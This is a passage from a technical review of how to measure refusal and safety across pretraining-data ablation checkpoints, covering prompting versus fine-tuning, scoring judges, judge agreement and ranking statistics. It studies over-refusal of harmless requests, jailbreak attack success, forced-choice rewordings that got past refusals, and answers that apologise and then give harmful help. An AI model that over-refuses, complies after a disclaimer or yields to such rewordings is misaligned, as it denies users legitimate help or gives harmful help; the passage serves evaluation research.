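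Harmless requests that sound harmful are the most important addition. They measure over-refusal, and they revealed the reversal between Llama and Mistral, which did not show up with harmful requests alone. Ideally, the test would pair each one with a similar harmful request, such as a question about blowing up a balloon with one about blowing up a house. The tester could then check how often the model refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one.

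### What the prompt saves

The compute for each method is easy to estimate. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and reading a token takes about 2. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, pretraining on 100 billion tokens takes about $10^{21}$ operations. If SFT uses 300,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, roughly the size of the dataset used by Minder and colleagues, it takes

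$$6 \times (1.7 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.5 \times 10^{18}$$

operations, or 0.15% of pretraining. Reading URIAL's 1,011 tokens before each of 1,000 questions takes

$$2 \times (1.7 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.011 \times 10^{6}) \approx 3.4 \times 10^{15}$$

operations, about 450 times fewer. The prompt is always the same, so the tester can also process it once and store the result. That reduces the reading to about $3.4 \times 10^{12}$ operations, which is much less than the model needs to write its answers. Both methods have to generate those answers, so the saving comes almost entirely from skipping the training.

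The absolute saving is small, even though the ratio is large. On an H100 GPU running at 40% of its peak speed, this SFT run would take about an hour and the uncached prompts about nine seconds. Real fine-tuning is often less efficient, but even the 16 GPU-hours that Sam and colleagues' recipe took are very little compared with pretraining.

The controls add little compute. Running 3,000 requests with each of eight versions of the prompt would mean processing 24 times as much input, which would take about 5% of the compute for one SFT run even without caching. Saving compute is therefore not a good reason for a team that chooses prompting to test only one prompt.

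Skipping fine-tuning saves little compute when making a final choice between five or ten pretrained checkpoints. Tuning each one adds 0.15% to its compute and produces a model much closer to the assistant that people will use. Three SFT runs with different seeds would add less than half a percent.

The saving matters more when there are many checkpoints or when each one took little training. Tuning 200 checkpoints from a single pretraining run would add 30% to the run's compute, while testing them with the prompt would add less than 0.1%. The final windows that Lu and colleagues compared contained only 500 million tokens, so the same SFT run would take 30% as much compute as training each window. The saving also matters more for very large models, because fine-tuning needs several times as much memory as generating text and may require hardware that the testers don't have.

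During a long training run, a team could use the prompt at every checkpoint and fine-tune only a few, including any where the prompted score suddenly changes. The fine-tuned checkpoints would show whether the prompt is tracking the behaviour the team cares about, and whether a rising score reflects safer behaviour or only a growing ability to follow examples.

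## Scoring: refusal, harm and incoherent text

After tuning or prompting a checkpoint, a tester has to decide how to score each answer. The small models in data ablations often repeat the request, change the subject or produce text that barely makes sense. Some scoring methods count such an answer as a successful attack and others count it as safe, so the choice of method alone can make the less safe of two weak checkpoints look safer.

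### One request, four answers

Suppose a user asks how to break into a house, and four checkpoints answer. The first declines. The second explains a method that would work. The third repeats the question, adds a few similar ones and drifts into an unfinished story about a burglar. The fourth writes "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then explains the method anyway. Three common scoring methods would probably label the answers like this.

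| Answer | Keyword matching | Harm classifier | Fulfilment judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Refused | Safe | Not fulfilled |
| Useful harmful answer | Attack succeeded | Unsafe | Fulfilled |
| Rambling text | Attack succeeded | Often unsafe | Not fulfilled |
| Apology, then the method | Refused | Unsafe | Fulfilled |

Keyword matching checks answers for stock refusal phrases, and its simplest version treats every answer without one as harmful. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of about 30 phrases. Under that rule, an incoherent answer raises the attack success rate (ASR) as much as one that helps with the harmful request.

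A harm classifier is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. A fulfilment judge, usually another language model, decides whether the user got what they asked for. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) defines fulfilment as substantial content that directly helps with the unsafe request. An opening disclaimer or apology doesn't change the verdict, and neither does "Sure, here is my response" if nothing useful follows. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also counts a disclaimer followed by harmful content as an answer. Of the three methods, a fulfilment judge comes closest to measuring what ASR is supposed to measure.

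Keyword matching and the fulfilment judge both give an ASR of 50% on these four answers, but they disagree on two of them. Equal ASRs are therefore weak evidence that two scoring methods agree on individual answers.

### Incoherent text that counts as harm

In June 2026, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, showed how large this problem can be. They fine-tuned four chat models, Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion, on five harmless datasets. They then asked each model 1,840 harmful questions and had Llama Guard 3, Meta's harm classifier, label the answers. To measure coherence, they used perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, scored by the older model GPT-2,

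$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_{\text{GPT-2}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

Two of the datasets had answers of one letter or one word, and models trained on them often answered the harmful questions that way too. Llama Guard labelled many of these answers unsafe, even though a single letter gives no harmful help. After training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3 8B's harmfulness rate rose from 6.8% to 35.8% and Qwen3 4B's from 27.0% to 48.7%. The two Llama models' rates rose by less than two points. Overall, harmfulness rates rose with perplexity. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the classifier was counting a lack of capability as a lack of safety.

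They argue that researchers should fine-tune towards a goal with checkable answers, choose the settings that reach it best, and only then interpret the safety score. They also recommend always measuring perplexity. The second recommendation matters more here, because task accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The Qwen3 8B model with the 35.8% harmfulness rate answered 91% of the science questions correctly, so the coherence check has to use the model's answers to the safety questions.

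Those were chat models that fine-tuning had damaged, but base models can have the same problem without any fine-tuning. In *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues, 2026), Llama Guard labelled 73% of the Falcon3 7B base model's answers to 200 harmful requests unsafe. The paper attributes much of this to "degenerate continuation rather than compliance", and one of the answers labelled unsafe was an unrelated Java file. A second classifier gave a rate of 70%, so checking one classifier against another would not have exposed the error. A keyword search found only 10 refusals, so the simplest keyword rule, which counts every other answer as a successful attack, would give an ASR of 95%.

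In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) scored answers from the Olmo 3 7B base model with WildGuard, an Allen Institute classifier that labels refusal and harm separately. When the model did not refuse a harmful XSTest request, WildGuard labelled 62% of its answers harmful, including some that only repeated the request.

A small calculation shows how this can reverse a ranking. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a checkpoint really fulfils, $I$ the share it answers incoherently, and $f$ the share of incoherent answers that a classifier labels unsafe. If the classifier makes no other mistakes, the measured rate is

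$$M = H + fI$$

Suppose checkpoint A fulfils 10% of requests and writes incoherent text for another 10%, while checkpoint B fulfils 6% and writes incoherent text for 40%. If the classifier labels half of the incoherent text unsafe, A scores 15% and B scores 26%, so A looks much safer. A perfect fulfilment judge would give 10% and 6%, which makes B look safer. Among coherent answers only, the rates are nearly equal, at about 11% and 10%. This last comparison best reflects willingness to help, although it may mislead if a checkpoint becomes incoherent mainly on requests it would otherwise have fulfilled.

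Perplexity catches only some of these failures. Text that repeats one sentence over and over is easy to predict, so its perplexity is low. An unrelated but well-formed Java file may also have fairly normal perplexity. A tester therefore needs to check whether the answer is relevant as well as fluent.

### Incoherent text that counts as safety

A judge that can only label responses as fulfilment or refusal errs in the other direction, because it counts nonsense as refusal. SORRY-Bench does this. When Xie and colleagues encoded its harmful requests with ciphers and similar schemes, the fulfilment rate of Mistral 7B's chat version fell from 67% to 2% or less. Most of the models could not follow the encoded requests and often wrote nonsense. GPT-4o followed them better, and its fulfilment rate rose by 12 to 16 points with two of the four encodings. A pretraining dataset that makes a model worse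 at understanding requests could lower its ASR in the same way.

The simplest remedy is to add a label. The judge in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) could mark an answer "invalid" if it was irrelevant or did not form a natural sentence. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) used three labels: refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. These distinguish a harmless answer from a refusal, but none clearly fits rambling text. Adding "invalid" would give four labels that cover nearly everything a weak checkpoint writes.

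### How far judges agree

The share of answers on which two judges agree can be misleading when one label is rare. Two judges that each call 5% of answers unsafe, choosing at random, will agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

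In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two language-model judges assessed whether the model had complied unsafely in 250 answers. They agreed on 95.2% of the answers, but their kappa was only 0.67. One judge flagged 21 answers and the other 19, which implies that both flagged 14 and they disagreed on 12. Disagreements of this size could easily produce a gap of a few points between two checkpoints.

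Xie and colleagues collected 7,040 human labels and used 4,400 of them to test automatic judges.

| Judge | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.37 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.39 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.53 |
| WildGuard | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on other human labels from the set | 0.81 |

The human annotators labelled whether each response fulfilled the request, which puts classifiers built to detect harm at a disadvantage. The winning judge also had an advantage because it was fine-tuned on labels for the same questions. Still, it scored the whole benchmark in about 11 seconds on one GPU, compared with over four minutes for GPT-4o, so saving compute is a poor reason to rely on keyword matching.

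Keyword matching did far better in the final-window experiment, which compared models that differed only in their last pretraining text. Lu and colleagues checked their ten phrases against WildGuard on five sets of requests, and the two methods agreed on 97% to 99% of the answers. Refusals and non-refusals were both common in that experiment, so chance explains little of the agreement. The methods probably agreed so often because every model learned to refuse from the same SFT data and used the same stock phrases. Prompted base models without this training may refuse in more varied words.

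The choice of detector still affected the size of the result. The safety text's average protection was 9.3 points with keyword detection and 8.2 with WildGuard. On AdvBench, the figures were 3.1 and 1.4. The direction of the effect never changed, but this check covers only refusal, so it doesn't show how often the answers that weren't refusals were harmful.

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) compared refusal judges on 20 models, including several Safety Pretraining checkpoints. Two people labelled 200 answers, one from each model to each of ten questions, and agreed on 195. ChatGPT-5's refusal counts correlated with the human counts at about 0.98, compared with 0.79 for the open model GLM-4 and 0.75 for keyword matching. Smaller open judges did worse or were inconsistent. Keyword matching wrongly counted some helpful answers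 as refusals because they contained a standard disclaimer, while the smaller judges often missed indirect refusals. Answers that began with a warning and then gave real guidance were a common source of error.

The correlation of 0.98 is encouraging, but only five of the ten questions were harmful. The correlation also compares each model's totals instead of individual answers, so mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out, as they did with the four answers about the break-in.

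A judge with a constant bias distorts a ranking of checkpoints less than one whose errors vary between models. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found only moderate agreement among four automatic judges, with an overall kappa of 0.56, but their trends were broadly consistent when averaged over many answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels for 6,642 answers and found that the judges' accuracy depended on which model had written the answer and could fall close to chance. Those answers were unusually hard cases, because most came from deliberate attacks and another automatic judge had already marked all of them harmful. Ablation checkpoints share an architecture and usually a tuning recipe, which should make the judge's errors more similar across them. But a dataset that changes how a model writes may also change how often the judge is wrong.

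Small models are again harder to score. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned on general instructions, Llama Guard's harmfulness scores and a SORRY-Bench judge's compliance scores agreed less closely for smaller models. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth pass over the data while compliance generally rose, so whether the extra training appeared to help would depend on the judge.

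The same judge may also not suit both harmful and harmless requests. Kim and Kim used separate instructions for each. Their safety judge counted an answer as compliant even if it refused and then offered generic suggestions. This is a cautious way to score harmful requests, but it would hide over-refusal on harmless ones.

### Scoring without free text

A tester can avoid incoherent answers by never letting the model write one. Multiple-choice questions, like those Tice and colleagues used, need only the probability of each letter. Log-probability scoring extends this to whole answers supplied by the tester. For a request $x$ and a supplied answer $a$ of $|a|$ tokens, a common score is

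$$S(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|}\log p(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})$$

Dividing by the length keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they contain more tokens. The tester can compare the score of a fixed refusal with that of a fixed harmful answer. This comparison needs no judge and has no sampling noise, and it can show a small change in preference long before the model's written answers change. These properties make it appealing for monitoring many checkpoints.

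But the method returns a preference even when the model is guessing. After SFT, the safety branch in the final-window experiment scored 24.8% on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. Similar scores at that level are little evidence that two checkpoints know the same amount. A refusal may also score well because that sentence was common in the training data, and a harmful answer may score badly because of its style.

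A choice between supplied answers also doesn't show what the model would write on its own. The Qwen3 8B model that got 91% on science questions could choose a letter reliably but had trouble writing a normal answer. Wording the request as a choice can change the behaviour being tested too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite research in which harmful requests rewritten as forced choices got past models' refusals.

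Reading only the probability of an opening refusal phrase is cheaper still. Wang and colleagues split the probability of an answer into an opening $c$ and a continuation $y$:

$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, c)$$

The probability of the opening is only the first factor. The checkpoint that apologised and then explained the break-in would score well on that factor and fail only on the second. The first factor is also easy to misread in a base model. On mathematics problems, "Okay" ranked 542nd on average as the Olmo model's first token. But the model's second most likely opening was a full stop and a blank line, and "Okay" was the most likely word after that. A tester who looked for "I'm sorry" only in the first position could miss refusals in the same way.

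### The minimum to report

A comparison of checkpoints needs at least four scores: the share of harmful requests fulfilled (the attack success rate, or ASR), the refusal rate on those requests, the refusal rate on harmless ones, and a measure of coherence or instruction following. Together they help distinguish changes that look identical in the ASR alone.

| Change from one checkpoint to another | Likely explanation |
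|---|---|
| Fulfilment falls, refusal rises, the other two stay level | The model is better at declining harmful requests |
| Fulfilment falls, refusal and over-refusal both rise | The model declines more of everything |
| Fulfilment falls, refusal stays level, coherence falls | The model is less able to answer |
| Fulfilment stays level, refusal falls | The model answers more often, but without giving more harmful help |

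*Safety Mid-Training* reports a clear case of the second pattern. Zhao and colleagues varied the share of unsafe prompts in the extra training data for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With only unsafe prompts, the ASR fell to zero, but over-refusal rose sharply and general performance dropped. The researchers would have chosen that mix based on the ASR alone, but after considering all the scores they preferred one with 25% unsafe prompts.

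Lu and colleagues also tested instruction following after preference tuning, using IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check. The web branch met every requirement in 17.0% of the prompts and the safety branch in 16.8%, so a difference in instruction following doesn't explain why one branch refused more.

The instruction-following score can come from a separate test like IFEval, but the share of invalid answers should come from the safety test, for both harmful and harmless requests. It is also worth having people label 50 to 100 answers from each checkpoint without knowing which model wrote them. Half the sample should be answers the judge called harmful and half answers it called safe, so that the labels can reveal both kinds of error.

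## How far the probes agree on a ranking

A team choosing between datasets mainly needs to rank its checkpoints correctly. A probe that overstates every attack success rate (ASR) by ten points would still give the right ranking. A bigger problem is that two reasonable, carefully scored probes can rank the same checkpoints differently.

### The cases side by side

The table gives each order from safest to least safe, except in the last row, which runs from least to most over-refusal. That row shows Kim and Kim's comparison of base models from three companies.

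| Experiment | Order under one probe | Order under another | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | Completion prompts: safety-pretrained, standard | SFT: near tie | Tied, then separated again after mathematics training |
| Sam and colleagues | Base model, ordinary sampling: safety data added later, safety data from the start | Base model, SafeBeam: from the start, added later | Reversed |
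| *Beyond Safe Data* | Completion prompts: safety verdicts, standard | Plain SFT: near tie | Tied, then separated again when the tuning data had verdicts |
| Tice and colleagues | Base model: alignment text, filtered, unfiltered, misalignment text | SFT and DPO: alignment text, misalignment text, filtered, unfiltered | Same winner, but last place moved up to second |
| Li and colleagues | Base model: clean web text, 10% 4chan | DPO: 10% 4chan, clean web text | Reversed |
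| Minder and colleagues | SFT on original answers, moral dilemmas: no clear lead for early reflections | SFT on matched answers: early reflections far ahead | Gap opened |
| Lu and colleagues, OLMo | SFT: near tie | SFT, then DPO: safety text, web text | Gap opened |
| Lu and colleagues, Pythia | SFT: web text, safety text | SFT, then DPO: safety text, web text | Reversed |
| Kim and Kim | SFT: Mistral, Gemma, Llama | URIAL prompt: Llama, Gemma, Mistral | Reversed, except for one pair in one condition |

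The best checkpoint changed in four of the nine rows. In four others, a clear gap either shrank to almost nothing or grew from almost nothing. These counts may overstate how often probes disagree, since researchers have more reason to write about a surprising reversal than about an unchanged ranking.

We also have little evidence on whether URIAL would rank pretraining datasets in the same order as SFT. In the table, only Kim and Kim compare an in-context prompt with fine-tuning, and they did not compare pretraining datasets.

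### Why the order changes

The ties are the simplest to explain. The safety data in the tuning recipe pushes all the scores close to the end of the scale. A team that sees scores bunched there can usually separate the checkpoints again by using harder requests or less safety data.

A match between the recipe and one of the checkpoints is harder to spot because it looks like an ordinary difference in safety. The verdicts in *Beyond Safe Data* and Minder and colleagues' matched answers both produced this kind of match, and SafeBeam has a similar effect during decoding. A team can find such a match only by trying a second recipe.

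Some datasets mainly change how a checkpoint responds to later training. Safety text at the end of pretraining made refusals harder to remove, and 4chan posts made toxic language easier to remove. The misalignment text in Tice and colleagues' experiment may have worked the same way, though the evidence comes from one pretraining run. Better scoring before the later training would not have helped much in the OLMo case, because the two branches actually refused about equally often at that point.

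Finally, a prompt can supply the behaviour it is meant to measure, as the example refusal in URIAL's prompt can. This may partly explain the reversal that Kim and Kim found, but they did not test what caused it.

Capability tests offer a little more evidence that example prompts can reorder models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its model rankings, made without examples in the prompt, with those from HELM, a public benchmarking project that includes examples. On ten benchmarks the rankings mostly agreed, with a mean correlation of 0.74. On four where models wrote free text and a program looked for an exact answer, the mean correlation was only 0.25, probably because the examples had shown the models the expected format. These correlations are rough because only three models appeared in both sets of results. Still, a free-text refusal test is more like those four benchmarks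 than like multiple choice.

Changing the questions can change the ranking, just as changing the probe can. Tice and colleagues also gave their base models a personality test. The filtered model had chosen fewer misaligned actions than the unfiltered one, but it scored worse on traits such as psychopathy. The researchers suspect that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave, so its answers were closer to random. Most of the personality differences disappeared after tuning. When two probes disagree, it is therefore worth checking first whether they used the same questions.

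### Putting a number on agreement

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$. It looks at every pair of checkpoints and asks whether both rankings put the same one ahead. If $C$ pairs agree and $D$ pairs disagree among $n$ checkpoints, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, the two rankings order a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs the same way, which is often easier to interpret. For example, a $\tau$ of 0.5 means they agree on three pairs out of four.

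The four main models in *Alignment Pretraining* make six pairs. These are the results on the article questions, with no system prompt after tuning.

| Pair | Fewer misaligned choices before tuning | Fewer misaligned choices after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment text, filtered | Alignment text (9.2% against 30.9%) | Alignment text (13.2% against 30.8%) |
| Alignment text, unfiltered | Alignment text (9.2% against 44.7%) | Alignment text (13.2% against 34.9%) |
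| Alignment text, misalignment text | Alignment text (9.2% against 50.8%) | Alignment text (13.2% against 26.9%) |
| Filtered, unfiltered | Filtered (30.9% against 44.7%) | Filtered (30.8% against 34.9%) |
| Filtered, misalignment text | Filtered (30.9% against 50.8%) | Misalignment text (26.9% against 30.8%) |
| Unfiltered, misalignment text | Unfiltered (44.7% against 50.8%) | Misalignment text (26.9% against 34.9%) |

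Four pairs agree and two disagree, so

$$\tau = \frac{4-2}{6} \approx 0.33$$

The tuned models ranked in the same order under all four system prompts the team tried, so the ranking probably does not depend on the prompt's wording.

The textbook questions also give 0.33, but there the unfiltered and misalignment base models scored 39.6% and 40.1%, which is a tie for practical purposes. A variant called $\tau_b$, which *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) uses to compare rankings of 29 models, corrects for ties. If $N$ is the number of pairs and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking,

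$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_1)(N-T_2)}} = \frac{4-1}{\sqrt{5\times 6}} \approx 0.55$$

Treating a gap of half a percentage point as a tie therefore raises the agreement from 0.33 to 0.55.

With so few checkpoints, even a high $\tau$ would mean little. Four models have 24 possible orders, so a random order would match a given one perfectly one time in 24 and would reach a $\tau$ of 0.33 or higher nine times in 24. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) calculated $\tau$ for five models and calls its values "descriptive rather than significant". The same caution applies here.

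Tice and colleagues published base and tuned scores for eleven checkpoints, including the versions trained on the documents late and three that combined filtering with alignment text. On the article questions, the two scores rank 46 of the 55 pairs in the same order and nine in the opposite order, which gives a $\tau$ of 0.67. But most of that agreement comes from the 30 easy pairs that compare a checkpoint with alignment text to one without it, all of which agree. Among the six checkpoints with alignment text, eight pairs agree and seven disagree, for a $\tau$ of 0.07.

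The base scores showed that alignment text helps, but they were almost no use for deciding how best to add it. Teams often have to make that kind of decision, choosing among several versions of a treatment that already seems to work.

A team may care more about the top of the ranking than the whole order. *Gold vs. Translation* counts how many models appear in the top three or top five of both rankings. Of the eleven checkpoints, two are in the top three both before and after tuning, and the checkpoint ranked first before tuning ranks third afterward.

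### When a ranking is only noise

Two rankings can also disagree because neither is reliable. If a checkpoint's true ASR is $p$ and the test has $n$ questions, the standard error of the measured ASR is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 questions, an ASR of 2% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and an ASR of 4% has one of about 2.0. The standard error of the gap between them is

$$\sqrt{1.4^2 + 2.0^2} \approx 2.4$$

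points, which is larger than the gap itself. Giving both checkpoints the same questions helps a little, because some requests are harder for every model to refuse. But even in the best case, where the safer checkpoint fails only on questions that the other one also fails, the ranking depends on two answers.

An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 2% and 4% requires about 1,100 questions. Making the requests harder can be more effective than adding questions. With only 100 questions, if harder requests raised the two rates to 20% and 40%, the gap would be 20 points with a standard error of about 6 points.

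The risk grows with the number of checkpoints. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true ASR of 4%. With 100 questions each, there is about a 60% chance that at least one will score 1% or lower, and a team could easily mistake that result for a success.

In the Synthetic Persona Pretraining team's preliminary report, the model trained with early reflections looked safer against jailbreaks than the one trained with late reflections. When readers questioned this, the team acknowledged that its safety tests were "quite saturated". Much of the difference came from one of the five sets of attacks, on which the early model had an attack success rate of 0% and the late one about 6%. In the full paper, Minder and colleagues used harder attacks, and the late model did as well as the early one or slightly better.

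*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* uses a simple check for saturation. It rescales the scores and drops any benchmark where the gap between the best model and the median one is below 0.05. Four benchmarks failed. *BenchBrowser* (2026) estimates how much a ranking changes because of sample size alone. It draws two separate random samples of questions from the same benchmark, ranks the models on each, and calculates $\tau$ between the two rankings. A safety team can do this by splitting its questions in half. If the two halves agree at only 0.4, agreement of 0.35 between two probes needs no deeper explanation.

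A small test ranks two models more reliably when the gap between them is large. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found this by comparing small subsets of several benchmarks with the full versions. It reports how far apart two models must be before the subset and the full benchmark reliably agree on the better one, with 80% agreement as its usual threshold. A similar figure for a safety test would be more useful to a team than the number of questions.

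More questions cannot remove the variation between training runs. If tuning seeds shift a checkpoint's ASR by a typical amount $\sigma_{\text{tune}}$, pretraining seeds shift it by $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$, and the team averages over $k$ tuning runs, the squared error for one dataset is roughly

$$\sigma_{\text{pre}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{tune}}^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

Suppose the pretraining seed and the tuning seed each add variation to the ASR with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 1,000 questions, three tuning runs and an ASR around 4%, the difference in ASR between two datasets has a standard error of about 3.4 points. With unlimited questions and tuning runs, the standard error would still be 2.8 points, because each dataset has only one pretraining run.

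The true size of $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ for safety is largely unknown, since most of these experiments pretrained once per dataset. The capability scores in *Alignment Pretraining* suggest it may not be small. Two models saw alignment text throughout pretraining, one with the other AI text filtered out and one with it left in. After tuning, they scored 84% and 74% on an easy science test, and 66% and 55% on a test of physical common sense. Removing text about AI should hardly affect either score. Tice and colleagues note that reshuffling the training data may have caused some of the fluctuation, and that they lacked the resources to measure it. Starting all the checkpoints from one shared run, as Lu and colleagues did, avoids much of this problem.

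### Tuning every model before the test

Researchers who compare models' general ability have studied disagreement between rankings on a much larger scale. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) pointed out that developers increasingly include pretraining data that resembles the tasks in popular benchmarks. A model may then outscore a better one because it trained on more of this data, though this isn't cheating. To correct for this, they trained every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it.

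*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied this idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The models came from six families, had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, and included both base models and assistants. For each benchmark, the researchers fine-tuned every model for five passes over that benchmark's own training questions, training only a small set of added weights. They tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. This produced 1,464 tuned models.

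They then ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated $\tau$ for every pair of benchmarks.

| Rankings compared | Without tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks, average | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pairs of mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Prediction of ordinary text and the benchmarks | 0.48 | 0.74 |

On average, two benchmarks agreed on the ranking of about 76% of model pairs before tuning and 88% after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A single common factor explained 86% of the variation in scores after tuning, up from 70%. Models pretrained with more compute scored higher on this factor.

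These results are good for comparing base models fairly, and *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (Zhang, 2026) recommends the method for choosing checkpoints and pretraining mixtures. But the study measured agreement between benchmarks under one method, not agreement between methods. High agreement among tuned scores doesn't mean an untuned score would have given the same order, and the low figure for NQ-Open suggests that it often would not.

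The researchers also left out six benchmarks because of anomalies, such as tuning that failed to improve more than a fifth of the models. This was sensible for their purpose, but it means the results cover tasks that models can learn well from the training questions.

Scores also depend on the choice of tuning data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on the MATH500 test varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the dataset. A fixed tuning recipe is meant to make comparisons fair, but the choice of data for it can change scores by more than many of the differences under study.

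Their alternative, from March 2026, uses reinforcement learning and needs only one labelled example. The model first trains on that example until it has learned the format. It then answers each benchmark question 32 times, and training rewards the answers that match the majority, without using the correct answers. The correlation between model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Changing the labelled example moved the MATH500 score by less than one point. In a trial with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the procedure took 6.6 times as long as testing the model directly, compared with 32 times for SFT.

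Wang and Heckel also used the method to compare base models with versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. Among 7-billion-parameter models, the fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points in the published scores. After every model received the same preparation, the lead almost vanished, though some models trained on a stronger model's answers kept an advantage.

### Predicting the tuned order from the base model

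Tuning every checkpoint would be unnecessary if a score from before tuning could predict the result. Zhang and colleagues found that base models' perplexity on ordinary text predicted their ranking after tuning quite well, with an average $\tau$ of 0.78. The average was 0.51 for models that had already been trained as assistants.

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, asked the same question about models of a single size. They continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in 50 ways, varying the training objective, the mix of sources and the filtering. They then fine-tuned every variant on common-sense reasoning, answering questions from retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory. For each of the 1,225 pairs of variants, they checked whether an indicator measured before fine-tuning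 correctly predicted which variant did better afterwards.

| Indicator before tuning | Common sense | Retrieved documents | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity at filling in missing spans | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Prompt with examples, retrieved documents | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Prompt with one example, common sense | 57% | 57% | 53% |
| Prompt with examples, from memory | 44% | 45% | 47% |

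Ordinary perplexity did worse than guessing, which would be right half the time. Its accuracy corresponds to a $\tau$ between about −0.24 and −0.34, compared with Zhang and colleagues' 0.78.

The difference in model size probably explains much of this. Zhang and colleagues' largest model was 200 times the size of their smallest, and larger models tend to be better both at predicting text and at learning a new task. Size can't make the probes agree when all the models are the same size. Zeng and colleagues also varied the training objective, and a model trained to fill in missing spans may predict the next word poorly but still fine-tune well. Perplexity may be somewhat less misleading for checkpoints that differ only in their data. But ablation checkpoints are all the same size, so the high agreement in the larger study is a poor guide to how far the probes will agree on them.

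The last two rows matter for in-context alignment. A prompt with examples of a task was not always the best predictor of fine-tuning on that task. It was slightly worse than chance for answering from memory and only a little better than chance for common sense. A prompt for answering from documents was the best predictor for every task except common sense. So a prompt full of refusals may not predict how well a checkpoint will refuse after tuning, even though the two seem similar.

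Combining all five indicators in a trained classifier raised the accuracy to around 75%. As with small benchmarks, accuracy depended on how far apart the two variants finished. It was near chance for the fifth of pairs that finished closest together and about 90% for the fifth that finished furthest apart. The classifier was better at making a shortlist. Each test group held 20 of the 50 variants, and the one that did best after tuning was always among the classifier's top seven or eight predictions.

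### Carrying the results over to refusal

None of these capability studies tested refusal, and their conclusions depend on assumptions that refusal may not meet.

Scores still vary widely after models are tuned on a mathematics benchmark, because some models can learn more mathematics than others. But almost any model can learn to decline a direct request for a bomb recipe, so tuning every checkpoint on a refusal benchmark's training data would probably reduce every attack success rate to zero. The rankings would then agree only because all the checkpoints were tied. To use train-before-test for refusal, a team would need test requests that stay difficult after tuning.

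The method also aims to remove the effects of earlier practice, but in a safety comparison that practice is often the intervention being tested, as with Maini and colleagues' refusal dialogues. Tuning every checkpoint on thousands of refusals would then even out the difference the team wanted to measure.

Safety tests give less support to a further assumption, that one underlying quality accounts for most of the scores and a model that does well on one test will do well on the others. In Minder and colleagues' comparison of small models, SafeLM had a lower attack success rate than any of the team's own variants but the worst score on the constitution questions. Late reflections also helped against jailbreaks but hardly at all on moral dilemmas. A team may have to rank models separately on refusals and values, and decide which ranking matters more for its product.

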